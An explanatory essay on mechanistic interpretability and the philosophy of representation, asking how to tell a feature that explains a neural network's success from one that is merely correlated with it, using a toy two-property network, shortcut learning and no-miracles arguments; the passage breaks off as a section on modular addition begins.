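# Simple features as explanations of a neural network's success, and how to tell them from accidental correlations

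## Features, mechanisms and correlations

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Engineers supply examples, and an optimisation procedure changes the weights a little at a time so that the outputs move closer to the right answers. The finished network may recognise handwriting, translate or write software, but nobody designed the steps it uses. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to recover those steps. Researchers rarely recover them completely. Far more often, they point to one simple property inside the network, such as a direction in its internal numbers that separates true statements from false ones, and propose it as the reason the network does well. That property may be the reason, or it may only be correlated with the network's success.

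### Networks, success and mechanisms

A neural network receives its input as a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses, and processes it in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the output on. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and one position in a layer's list is a unit, or neuron. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations vary with the input. Researchers can read any activation exactly, and they can overwrite one partway through and let the rest of the computation continue. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) discusses how odd it is that people can see all of the arithmetic and still not understand the system.

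Task success means accuracy on a stated task and a stated distribution of inputs (which inputs occur and how often). A digit reader that gets 99% of neatly scanned postcodes right may do badly on photographs of shop signs, and an explanation of its success on postcodes need not explain its performance on signs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines a mechanistic explanation as relative to a behaviour and a distribution. On this view, an account of why a language model copies a name in one family of prompts does not explain how the same model answers factual questions.

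The mechanism is the full step-by-step path by which the network turns an input into an output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends a more general notion from the philosophy of science, in which a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised so that together they produce some phenomenon. In a network, the entities are units, groups of units and layers, and the activities are the arithmetic. Researchers often draw a mechanism as a circuit, a part of the network's computation in which nodes are components or features and edges show information passing between them.

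A network's accuracy does not show which mechanism it uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that two models can give the same outputs on every input but compute them in radically different ways. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish two standards for explanations. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps match the network's as well. A claim that one feature explains a network's success falls between these standards. Matching outputs cannot establish the claim, because it concerns the inside of the network, but it leaves most of the intermediate steps undescribed.

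### What counts as a feature

"Feature" is probably the most debated core concept in mechanistic interpretability, according to *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The debate is partly due to ambiguity, since the word sometimes refers to something in the network, such as a neuron that responds to curves, and sometimes to something in the picture, such as the curve itself. Williams and colleagues call the neuron the vehicle and the curve the content, terms they borrow from philosophy. People who use "feature" to mean the vehicle still disagree about its form. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, linear directions and the nodes of circuits among the candidates. A linear direction is a weighted sum of many activations,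 and researchers turned to directions largely because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

Some definitions of a feature assume more. In an older one, which *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* criticises, features are the properties of the input that would each reliably get their own neuron in a large enough network. Accepting this means believing that the world is already divided into such properties. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects how that concept shows up in behaviour. This is sensible for their purposes, but awkward for anyone who wants to test whether a feature matters, because every feature has causal effects by definition.

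In a broader sense, a feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the network's activations carry, meaning that someone who knew the activations could tell better than chance whether the property holds. The network may or may not use the property. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the same distinction when they set out three conditions, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, for activations to represent a property. The activations must contain information about the property; the network must use that information, so that performance drops when an experimenter removes it; and an experimenter must be able to make the network misrepresent the property by inserting the information where it does not belong. A feature in the broader sense needs to meet only the first condition.

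A feature explains a network's success if the network uses it and succeeds because of that use. A feature that is merely correlated with the success does not help produce it.

### Minimal features

The phrase "minimal realisable feature" has no settled meaning in the literature. A workable definition is a property that a real network can have and that is enough for the task success in question, when no weaker property is enough.

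The requirement that a real network can have the property rules out ideal guides that aren't available. For example, whether a patient fell ill a year later would settle many diagnoses, but no network can determine it from today's scan. A property is "enough" if a rule with access only to that property would match the network's accuracy on the stated distribution. One property is "weaker" than another if it follows from the other but not conversely. Suppose the task is to say whether a handwritten digit is 5 or more. Knowing the exact digit would be enough, but so would knowing only whether it is 5 or more, which is weaker because it follows from the exact digit but doesn't determine it. Without the condition about weaker properties, the definition would be nearly empty, because the entire input is always enough for whatever the network does with it.

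*Towards Formal XAI* (2022) defines an explanation of a single classification as a set of input values that guarantees the outcome. An explanation is minimal if removing any one value breaks that guarantee, and minimum if no other explanation is smaller. A minimal explanation is not always a minimum one. In the paper's running example, a small network receives three inputs, all equal to 1. The first two together form a minimal explanation because neither guarantees the outcome alone, but the third input does so by itself. Finding one minimal explanation therefore does not rule out others.

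These definitions concern parts of a single input, whereas the working definition concerns a property inside the network and accuracy over many inputs. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) gives a probabilistic version that is closer to the working definition. This version fixes a distribution and a probability threshold, and requires the classification to stay the same with at least that probability when the remaining input values vary according to the distribution.

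The working definition does not require the network to use the property. A property could meet all three conditions even if the network achieved its score in some other way, so "minimal" and "explanatory" are separate claims that need separate evidence.

### Three kinds of accidental correlation

A feature can correlate with success by accident in at least three ways. The first is that a cue happens to accompany the right answer in the data. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) studies this in robot controllers that receive an instruction in words and a camera image. If each instruction tends to come with its own irrelevant visual cue during training, the controller can learn to act on the cue and ignore the words. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut.

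Researchers define shortcuts in different ways. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, identify three approaches. These define a shortcut as a feature that gives high accuracy on data like the training data but fails when the data shift, as a feature whose link with the answer is not causal, or as a feature that small adversarial changes to the input can disrupt. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a more exact definition. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part, where the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks during training, but adds none once the system is in use. This definition misses one case. If the core part already determines the answer completely, no cue can add information to it, so nothing counts as spurious, even if a network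 ignores the core part and relies on the cue.

Li and colleagues cover that case by making "shortcut" a comparison between two features in a given model. Their example is a set of handwritten digits in red or green, where the task is to sort the digits into those below 5 and those of 5 or more. Take all pairs of images that differ in colour but belong to the same digit class. Compute the share of pairs to which the model gives the same answer, minus the share whose right answers are the same; call this *S*(colour). Define *S*(digit) in the same way on pairs that differ in digit class but match in colour. The shortcut bias is

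(*S*(digit) − *S*(colour)) / 2.

A model that uses only colour gives different answers wherever the colours differ, although the right answers are the same, so *S*(colour) = 0 − 1 = −1. By the same reasoning *S*(digit) = 1 − 0 = 1, and the bias is 1, the largest possible value. A model that uses only the digit has a bias of 0. This definition is very permissive. Li and colleagues prove that wherever a core feature exists, any model with accuracy strictly between 0 and 1 has some shortcut relative to it. In most cases one can see why by treating the model's own answers as the shortcut feature. Saying that a model has a shortcut in this sense may therefore mean little more than that it makes mistakes.

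A shortcut is accidental relative to the task, but it can still be the true explanation of the network's score. Li and colleagues recall that image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, often rely on local texture where people rely on shape, so they may classify a hairless cat as an elephant. Texture does not make something a cat, but if the classifier's use of texture produces its accuracy on a given set of photographs, then texture explains that accuracy, and an analyst who rejected it as spurious would misunderstand the network. Zhao makes the general point that the target of explanation is the trained model, not the human concept that the model appears to use.

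The second kind of accidental correlation occurs inside the network, between an activation and a property that the network never uses. Photographs of boats nearly always contain water, so a boat recogniser's activations might reveal whether water is present even if its output depended only on the shape of the hull. Zhao warns that a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations, may pick up such a correlation. More data of the same type will not expose the mistake, because the correlation is real even though the activation has no causal effect on the answer.

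The third accident happens when an analyst looks at so many candidates that some are bound to fit by chance. Suppose the right answers to a yes-or-no task are evenly split, and an analyst compares them with the outputs of 1,000 units that respond at random, using 20 inputs. Each unit has about a 0.6% chance of matching the right answer on 16 or more of the 20, so the analyst should expect about six units that look at least 80% accurate. On fresh inputs their accuracy would fall to around 50%, which distinguishes this accident from the boats and the water. Real searches are far wider than 1,000 candidates. Sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting activations into candidate features without human labels, have produced millions of them from large models, and Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often validate interpretability methods by intuitive plausibility instead of rigorous testing.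 Searching widely and trusting plausible-sounding labels makes it easy to find features that are not there.

### A two-property toy network

A very small network illustrates these distinctions. Every input has two yes-or-no properties, A and B. For example, A could be "the digit is 5 or more" and B could be "the ink is green". Each is true for half of the inputs, and they agree on 90% of inputs. The right answer is +1 if A is true and −1 if it is false. The hidden unit h1 is +1 when A is true and −1 when it is false, and h2 does the same for B. The output is the sign of h1.

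These conditions determine the whole distribution. A must be true without B as often as B is true without A, so the 10% of cases where they disagree split evenly between the two.

| A | B | Share of inputs | h1 | h2 | Right answer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 45% | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| true | false | 5% | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| false | true | 5% | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| false | false | 45% | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

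The network's accuracy is 100%. A rule that answered according to B would be right on 90% of inputs, and the correlation between h1 and h2 is 0.8. The unit h2 accurately represents B but has no path to the output.

Here the minimal feature is A. The network has it, and it is sufficient. The only property weaker than a yes-or-no property is one that never varies, and a rule based on that would be no better than chance, at 50% accuracy. B is not weaker than A, because neither property determines the other, and B is not quite sufficient.

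Unlike the toy network, real networks spread many properties over the same units, and nobody knows their mechanisms in advance. The toy network's mechanism is given by its definition, so we can check whether a method of analysis identifies it correctly.

One variant adds a third hidden unit, h3, which copies A just as h1 does. The output is now the sign of h1 + h3, which is always +2 or −2 because the two units always agree. The variant gives the same answer as the original on every input, and A is its minimal feature too, but A now reaches the output along two paths instead of one.

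## What it takes for a feature to explain success

In the two-property toy network, h1 and h2 both carry information about A, the property that determines the right answer, but only h1 has a path to the output, so only h1 helps explain the score. We can say this because we know the wiring. For a brain or a large network, we would need a general account of what makes some correlations explanatory and others not. Philosophers of cognitive science were working on such accounts well before language models existed, because the same problem arises whenever neuroscientists find a cell whose firing correlates with something in an animal's surroundings.

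### Correlations that explain directly

The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, starts from a very weak relation. One item, *a*, carries correlational information about another, *b*, if the state of *a* makes a difference to how probable some state of *b* is:

P(*b* is G | *a* is F) ≠ P(*b* is G).

In the toy network, A is true on half of all inputs but on 90% of the inputs where h2 is +1, so h2 carries correlational information about A. Nearly everything carries correlational information about something, so Shea adds two restrictions.

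One condition is that the correlation must be exploitable. It has to hold throughout some region (a place, a period or a set of cases) for a single reason, so that someone who notices it can rely on it in further cases. Shea's example is a shade of green that indicates a harmful bacterium when it appears on meat. A person who falls ill after eating green meat may start to avoid everything of that shade, including certain leaves. If the shade happens to indicate a toxin in the leaves, the person is right to avoid them only by luck, since the bacterium has nothing to do with the toxin. This condition rules out units that match the right answers by chance on 20 inputs, but it allows shortcuts. If somebody coloured most of the high digits in a dataset green, the correlation between colour and digit holds throughout the dataset for a single reason.

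The other restriction is that the correlation must help to explain how the system achieves its task functions. A task function is an outcome that a system produces robustly, across a range of inputs and conditions, and that some process has stabilised. That process may be natural selection, learning from feedback or the outcome's contribution to an organism's survival, and deliberate design can take its place. For a trained network, the obvious candidate is training. Shea uses the term "unmediated explanatory information" for exploitable correlational information, carried by a system's components, that plays an unmediated role in explaining how the system achieves its task functions by running an algorithm on those components. A correlation plays only a mediated role if the explanation needs a further correlation to work. On Shea's account, a component that carries unmediated explanatory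 information about a condition represents that condition.

His simplest illustration is a machine that travels along a line until it reaches a power source. One component, r, correlates with the machine's position and another, t, with the location of the power source. A third computes t − r, and a fourth turns the difference into a speed. These correlations explain why the machine arrives. If light falls on the workbench from one side, r also correlates with brightness. That correlation is real and exploitable, but it explains the arrival only through position, because we would have to add that brightness varies with distance along the bench.

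In a later reply to three reviewers of the book, Shea gives the example of a rat at location L in a maze that sees where some food is and takes an efficient route there. Suppose the rat has set off from L before and found food, and this reward reinforced the whole pattern of computation and behaviour. A place cell, a neuron that fires when the animal is in a particular place, was firing at the time. The firing correlates with the rat being at L, being somewhere with a little black dot on the floor, and being somewhere from which certain visible features appear at certain angles to one another. Setting off in that direction led to food because the rat was at L. Neither the dot nor the angles caused the reward, and an explanation could mention them only by adding that they make it likely that the rat is at L.

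The rat may well recognise L by the visual angles, but this makes no difference to Shea's test, which concerns what caused the reinforcement and not how the cell comes to correlate with the place. The test has an awkward consequence for shortcuts. If we rewire the toy network so that its output is the sign of h2, it answers by ink colour and gets 90% of inputs right. If training produced this wiring, it did so because the answers were mostly correct, meaning that they mostly agreed with A. The perfect match between h2 and B explains the score only if we add that B and A agree on 90% of inputs. So by Shea's test, h2 represents "the digit is 5 or more" and is wrong one time in ten, even though it responds only to ink colour.

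Shea's account allows a network to represent the ink at an earlier stage of the computation. In one of his cases, an organism learns to reach for a moving object by combining early signals about colour and local motion into a later signal about the object's direction. Although the reward depends only on the direction, the early signals still represent colour and local motion on his account, because those conditions explain how the later signal comes to track the direction. A deeper network with one unit for green ink feeding another unit for the digit could therefore represent both. In the rewired toy network, a single unit serves as both the ink detector and the digit detector, and it represents only the digit.

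### Whether success fixes a single content

Frances Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, doubts that Shea's account fixes a single content (what a representation is about) without appealing to the explainer's interests. She uses the standard example of a frog that snaps its tongue when a cell in its visual system fires. In the frog's normal surroundings, the firing correlates with flies, small dark moving things and nutritious flying objects. In his book, Shea chooses the last, because the others explain the frog's nourishment only when combined with a further correlation.

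Egan accepts that the correlation with nutritious objects is objective, but objects that the other two are equally objective, and that the frog exploits its link with small dark moving things just as much as its link with food. The explanation in terms of food is simpler only because we have already described the task as getting food. She argues that the preference for simple and transparent explanations belongs to theorists, so it cannot settle what a frog's cell represents.

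She also thinks that content is dispensable. A full explanation of the animal's success has to cite the correlation between the internal structure and the world, but on her view, calling the structure a representation is a convenient gloss that adds nothing essential. She illustrates this with toads, following the philosopher Karen Neander. Certain cells in the toad's brain respond to moving wormlike shapes, and describing them that way is useful because a toad ignores food that does not look wormlike and snaps at wormlike things that are not food.

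Shea answers the first objection by pointing to causes. The frog survives because there was a fly, or something nutritious, where its tongue landed, and the insect's being black did not help nourish the frog. Similarly, an object's volume may correlate with its mass, but its mass tips the scales, regardless of which is easier to explain. He concedes that this leaves some indeterminacy, for example between "fly" and "flying nutritious object". He answers the second objection by saying that robust correlations can show how an animal reliably brings about an outcome, but not why that outcome counts as a success.

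Shea's first answer is stronger for trained networks than for frogs, because engineers can look up what the feedback depended on. But Egan is right that there is more than one objective correlation to cite, and which one we need depends on the question. To explain why training produced h2 in the rewired network, we should cite its agreement with A. To predict what the network will do with digits in black ink, we should cite B, just as describing the toad's cells in terms of wormlike shapes predicts when it will snap. To explain the 90% score, we need both the network's use of B and the rate at which B agrees with A in the data. Saying only that the network represents whether the digit is 5 or more would be correct by Shea's standard but would hide the shortcut.

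### Harding's three tests

Harding's three conditions for representing a property, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopted, are information, use and possible misrepresentation. Most of her *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* is about turning each condition into an experiment. She divides a network at one layer, so that the upstream part turns an input into a list of activations, *h*, and the downstream part turns *h* into an output. She then tests whether *h* represents some property Z, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.

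The test for information is a successful probe, meaning one that predicts Z from *h* with a low average loss (a penalty for improbable right answers) on inputs outside its training data. The justification comes from information theory. The mutual information between Z and *h* is

I(Z; *h*) = H(Z) − H(Z | *h*),

where H(Z) is the average uncertainty about Z, and H(Z | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations. A probe's expected loss is never lower than H(Z | *h*), so subtracting the loss from H(Z) gives an amount of information that must be present. In the toy network the uncertainty about A is 1 bit. The best probe for A that looks only at h2 has an expected loss of about 0.47 bits, so h2 carries about 0.53 bits of information about A. In the original wiring, none of it reaches the output.

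Testing whether the network uses information about Z requires an intervention. The experimenter alters *h* so that probes for Z become less certain, while probes for other properties give nearly the same predictions as before. If the network's output then gets worse in the expected way, the network uses that information. Harding gives the example of a model that has to continue "the man with the children" and initially puts 99% on "is" and 1% on "are". If losing information about grammatical number moves the model to 50% on each, it was using that information. If the model instead moves to 99% on "was", its output is worse, but the intervention has evidently damaged something else.

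To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter instead picks an input on which the network fails and shifts *h* so that the probes for Z move towards the true label. If the output improves in the expected way, *h* was misrepresenting Z. Harding imagines a language model that wrongly judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher who suspects that the model has taken "waltzes" for a verb. If the researcher is right, correcting the part of speech in the activations should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

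Harding presents these as idealised targets that real experiments can only approximate. Nobody can train every plausible probe, or check that an intervention has left every other property alone. Correlated properties cause the most trouble, as the rewired toy network shows. Because h2 is a single number, removing its information about B also removes its information about A, so the drop in accuracy does not show which of them the network was using. Harding allows that in some such cases it may be indeterminate which property the activations represent, and she mentions a partial remedy, which is to experiment on inputs where the two properties differ. On the 10% of inputs where A and B differ, h2 always has the wrong value for A, and correcting it repairs every answer. By her third test, as on Shea's account, h2 therefore misrepresents the digit on those inputs. The test counts all of the network's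 failures as mistakes about the digit, but it does not show that the network was relying on ink.

### Causal sensitivity and success relevance

Harding's criteria are relative to a task, and Cameron Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, thinks this makes them too narrow. For Yetman, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. These conditions don't require success. A map of Toronto helps a traveller who holds it the right way round and reliably misleads one who lines up its compass rose backwards, but it is a map of Toronto in both cases. Conversely, a map that is right only about the highways will serve a driver who never leaves them.

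The point about the backwards compass also applies to the toy network. If the output were the sign of −h1, h1 would carry exactly the same information about A, but accuracy would drop from 100% to 0%. So a feature never explains success by itself. The explanation must also include how later parts of the network use the feature, although this can be as brief as "the output is the sign of h1". Harding's relativity to a task is an advantage when explaining accuracy on a stated task, since the same feature may account for success on one task and play no role in another.

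Yetman also considers the rival explanation that the network has memorised pairs of inputs and outputs and uses no general feature. The main evidence against this comes from Othello-GPT, a language model that researchers trained on millions of move sequences from the board game Othello without telling it the rules. At its best, 99.99% of its moves were legal. The researchers then retrained it on data that lacked a quarter of the game tree and tested it on ordinary games, where 99.98% of its moves were legal. A look-up table would have had no entries for many of those positions. Yetman regards such results as strongly suggestive of a representation, but not as proof of one. They also leave open which features of the board the network relies on.

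Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, takes up that last problem for structural correspondences. A structural correspondence pairs internal states with outside things so that the relations among the states match the relations among the things, as distances on a map match distances on the ground. Researchers have found many of these in language models. For example, activations from prompts about historical events line up by date along certain directions. Such correspondences are easy to find, because with enough freedom in the pairing almost any structure corresponds to almost any other. Williams therefore asks whether the network uses the correspondence, and divides this into two questions.

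Causal sensitivity means that later processing depends on the internal structure. Williams borrows an example from Shea in which neurons differ slightly in colour, and their hues happen to mirror some relation among things in the environment. Nothing in the brain reacts to a neuron's hue, so the hues represent nothing. Williams also discusses a better candidate, from an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. They found that a language model answering "What is the capital of Poland?" adds a particular vector to its activations, which changes its provisional answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while the model processed a prompt about China moved the answer towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so this is partial evidence that the model is sensitive to the relation between its activations for a country and for that country's capital.

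An internal structure is relevant to success if success depends on how closely that structure corresponds to the outside one. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might happen to mirror distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the brain were sensitive to the distances between its activity patterns, the match would not explain how well the frog catches flies. In the original toy network, h1 is relevant to success because making it wrong about A on 5% of inputs would lower accuracy to 95%. Making h2 wrong about anything would not affect accuracy.

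This test depends on what counts as success, which Williams determines from the model's training, as Shea's account would suggest. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name capitals, but succeeded if its task is to predict the next word people are likely to write. Pre-training, the first stage, rewards only the prediction of text, while later training on human ratings can reward an answer for being true. Two models that give the same answer may therefore be succeeding at different tasks, and different correspondences may explain their success.

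Williams proposes an experiment to separate two candidates, the real pairs of countries and capitals and the pairs that appear together most often in text, where Australia probably goes with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos. An experimenter could alter the model's activations to bring them closer to one pattern or the other and see which change helps the model more. Chen and colleagues did something similar with geography. When they pushed a model's activations away from a city's true coordinates, it became markedly worse at naming the city's country. Williams points out that they tested no rival correspondence, and that they scored the answers by truth although the models had been trained only to predict text.

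### From success to accurate representation

All of these accounts are ways to judge whether a candidate feature explains success. A bolder argument infers from the success itself that the network must contain an accurate representation. It comes from an old argument in the philosophy of science, that the predictive success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* (Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel 2024) extends this argument to networks, replacing approximate truth with accurate representation because a network contains no sentences that could be true. Its main case is AlphaFold2, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. In a 2020 competition that compared predictions with experimentally determined structures, AlphaFold2's median error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (an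 ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the runner-up.

Let S mean that a system is successful and T that it represents its target accurately. The simple form of the argument is that P(S | T) is high and P(S | not T) is low, so P(T | S) is high. This is the base-rate fallacy, which Dieks (2024), in *The probabilistic no-miracle argument*, also singles out as a weak point. The conclusion depends on how common accurate systems were to begin with, and the premises leave that out. Suppose that an accurate system succeeds with probability 0.9 and an inaccurate one with probability 0.1, but that only 1% of systems are accurate. Bayes's theorem gives

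P(T | S) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.08.

More than nine in ten successful systems would then be inaccurate. A defender of the argument cannot assume that accurate systems are common, because the opponent disputes this.

Rowbottom and colleagues avoid the fallacy by using a version that the philosophers Dawid and Hartmann worked out for scientific theories. It adds one observable quantity, the share of systems in the field that succeed. Suppose that this share is 0.3 and that the two likelihoods are 0.9 and 0.1 as before. If *p* is the share of accurate systems, then

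0.3 = 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*), so *p* = (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25.

With this prior, Bayes's theorem gives

P(T | S) = (0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.225 / 0.3 = 0.75.

In a field of 1,000 systems, 250 would be accurate, and 225 of these would succeed. Of the 750 inaccurate ones, 75 would succeed. Three quarters of the 300 successful systems would therefore be accurate. The argument works even if success is uncommon, and it doesn't require guessing the prior. Rowbottom and colleagues claim only that the argument is as good as the standard argument about scientific theories, not that it is sound. They accept that a critic could take the comparison as a reason to reject both.

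### Success without accuracy

The calculation relies on inaccurate systems rarely succeeding. Nobody observes that probability, and the success rate does not reveal it. If we keep the success rate at 0.3 and the likelihood for accurate systems at 0.9, the conclusion changes quickly:

| Chance that an inaccurate system succeeds | Implied share of accurate systems | Chance that a successful system is accurate |
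|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 29% | 88% |
| 0.10 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.20 | 14% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 23% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 0% |

Rowbottom and colleagues do not estimate the figure for AI systems. They suppose it is low, because a version of AlphaFold2 that systematically misrepresented proteins, for instance by violating geometrical constraints, would be far less likely to do well. But a system that tracks something correlated with the target in the test data is a more serious rival than one that gets its subject systematically wrong. The rewired toy network does this and scores 90%, and an image classifier that relies on texture can also score well on photographs. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) raises a related worry, that a network's internal representations may be flawed even when it performs well on benchmarks, and distinguishes a representation that is adequate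 for solving a task from an ideal one.

Limiting the argument to systems with many successful novel predictions, as a defender might, helps only if the new cases break the accidental link. The rewired network would still get about 90% of ten thousand new digits from the same source right, because the ink would still match the digit. So an inaccurate system's chance of success depends heavily on how far the test inputs differ from the training inputs, and may be 0.1 on one test and 0.9 on another. Experiments on shortcuts try to measure this difference directly.

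We could also save the inference by saying that the rewired network does represent its target accurately, since h2 agrees with A on 90% of inputs and Shea's test makes A its content, but this would make the conclusion nearly trivial. Whatever produces a network's answers will correlate with the right answers about as well as the network scores, so "accurate representation" would mean little more than "good score". If accuracy requires more, such as tracking the digit itself and not something that correlates with it, the conclusion is interesting again. But then networks that use shortcuts succeed without accurate representation, and the probability in the table's first column goes up.

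AlphaFold2 may be an unusually favourable case. Its designers built in knowledge about proteins, including that evolutionarily related proteins fold in similar ways and that any physically possible structure must satisfy certain geometrical constraints. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation*, argues that generic networks with minimal theoretical constraints fall short of the conditions for scientific representation, and that theoretically motivated constraints can help to meet them. On that view, a conclusion about AlphaFold2 does not extend to a general-purpose network that scores equally well.

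*Explaining AI's successes* (2026), by the team behind the 2024 argument, weakens that argument's conclusion. It replaces representations with "quasi-representations", which would count as representations if they were about something, and applies the idea to GraphCast, a weather forecasting system. This makes the argument easier to accept for anyone who doubts that a network's internal states can be about anything. The problem of shortcuts remains, because the argument still infers something hidden inside the network from its predictive success, and a unit that follows ink colour is also hidden inside the network and produces predictive success.

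Even a sound argument of this kind would not identify a feature. Rowbottom and colleagues say that theirs does not show how AlphaFold2 represents proteins. Yao and Hagar raise a harder objection, that people can read conflicting features from the same network. In the original toy network, for example, one analyst could fit a probe for A to h1 and another could fit one to h2, and their readings would contradict each other on one input in ten. We cannot use the network's perfect score to choose between them, because it measures the performance of the whole network. Here we know the right answers, which favour h1, but a scientist hoping to learn something new from a network would not have them.

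An intervention would rule out h2 in this case, because changing it does not affect the output. The result would be less clear if the output were the sign of 2h1 + h2. Changing h2 would then change the total, which is 3 when both units are +1 and 1 when h1 is +1 and h2 is −1, but it would never change the answer. An analyst would conclude that the network uses both features if they measured the total, but only one if they measured accuracy.

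## How simple an explanation can be

An explanation of that last network's accuracy should leave out h2. This makes the explanation shorter and avoids falsely suggesting that the network would have scored differently if h2 had behaved differently.

### Why less detail can explain more

The philosopher James Woodward calls the relevant standard proportionality. A proportional cause is specific enough to settle the effect and no more specific than that. In the usual illustration, from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet triangle. If we say that it pecked because the triangle was scarlet, we wrongly suggest that it would have ignored a crimson one. If we say that it pecked because the triangle was coloured, we wrongly suggest that it would have pecked at a blue one. In the toy network's task, "the output was +1 because the digit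 was a 7" is too specific in the same way as "scarlet", since a 6 would have given the same output.

The philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice ask how a model that omits or falsifies nearly everything about its subject can explain anything. One of their examples is a fluid simulation in which identical particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid and collide according to a few fixed rules. Real fluids don't work this way, but the simulated fluid's average flow through a pipe matches theirs. Batterman and Rice think the explanation depends on a separate argument, not on the grid's resemblance to water. The argument is that a very large class of systems, including both the grid and water, behaves alike at large scales whatever the particles are like. So a short account of a network would also need some reason to think that the parts it leaves out make no difference.

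Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that simplicity is not what gives understanding. One of her examples is Thomas Schelling's simulation of segregated neighbourhoods, which places two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. By the time the coins stop moving, the board is segregated. The model is very simple, but until researchers had evidence that such preferences drive where real people move, it showed only how segregation could arise. If institutional racism had caused all real segregation, the model would have explained none of it. Sullivan calls this lack of evidence connecting a model to its target link uncertainty. She also argues that hidden detail can be harmless. A climate model might compute factorials by either of two quite different procedures, and a climatologist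 could use it to explain a weather pattern without knowing which.

Sullivan is writing about models that help people understand something else, but her point also applies to understanding the network itself. A simple account of a network does not explain it without evidence that the network works that way.

### Summaries of the input and of the data

Statisticians define exactly when a summary has enough detail and no more. A statistic is any summary of data. It is sufficient for an unknown quantity if the full data add no information about that quantity once the statistic is known. A sufficient statistic is minimal if it can be computed from every other sufficient statistic. Suppose we toss a coin ten times to estimate its bias. The number of heads is sufficient, because the order of the tosses adds no information about the bias. The number of heads in the first five tosses and the number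 in the last five are together also sufficient, but not minimal.

The philosopher Tim Räz applies this to deep learning. He shows that minimal sufficient statistics correspond to a notion in Wesley Salmon's account of statistical explanation, in which we divide cases into groups so that no further relevant division would change the probability of the outcome. The connection to neural networks is the information bottleneck, a theory on which training looks for an internal summary *T* of the input *X* that keeps information about the answer *Y* and discards the rest. In symbols, it minimises

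I(*X*; *T*) − β I(*T*; *Y*),

where I is mutual information and β sets how much compression a bit of information about the answer is worth. Researchers dispute whether ordinary training really compresses in this way.

In the toy network's task, the four combinations of A and B form a sufficient summary, and merging the combinations that share the same value of A gives the minimal one. Whenever the input fully determines the right answer, the minimal sufficient statistic is the right answer, up to relabelling. The working definition of a minimal feature leads to the same result at 100% accuracy, because the weakest property that is enough for perfect answers is the answer itself. "The network succeeds because it carries the right answer" is proportional and true, but it explains almost nothing. A useful explanation has to include something about how the network finds the answer, or about why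 the answer could be found.

Large networks often do well on new data even when they have more parameters than training examples, although classical statistical learning theory predicts that such networks may fit noise and do badly. In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, Batterman and Woodward (2025) trace the wrong prediction to the theory's assumption that the data can follow any probability distribution. Photographs are much more regular than this assumption requires. In pictures that Ruderman and Bialek took in a New Jersey park, the distribution of contrast kept the same shape when they averaged the pixels over larger and larger blocks. Reducing every pixel to pure black or white changed the exponent that describes this regularity only from 0.19 to 0.20.

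They propose that image classifiers succeed by picking up correlations among three or more pixels. For handwritten digits, they measured how often three pixels at fixed offsets from one another are all white, and this frequency partly separates sevens from fours. The evidence that networks use such statistics is weaker. It comes mainly from a one-neuron model whose decision boundary follows first the average of each class, then the spread, then finer structure, and from networks that other researchers trained on altered copies of an image collection.

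This explains why many different networks can succeed on photographs, which is the kind of question minimal models are good for answering. It explains much less about any one network, because classifiers that rely on texture, shape or the colour of the ink all exploit correlations among pixels.

### Addition on a circle

Researchers have looked for both a short explanation and a full mechanism in networks that do modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. Clocks use modulus 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 10 + 3 = 13, which leaves remainder 1.

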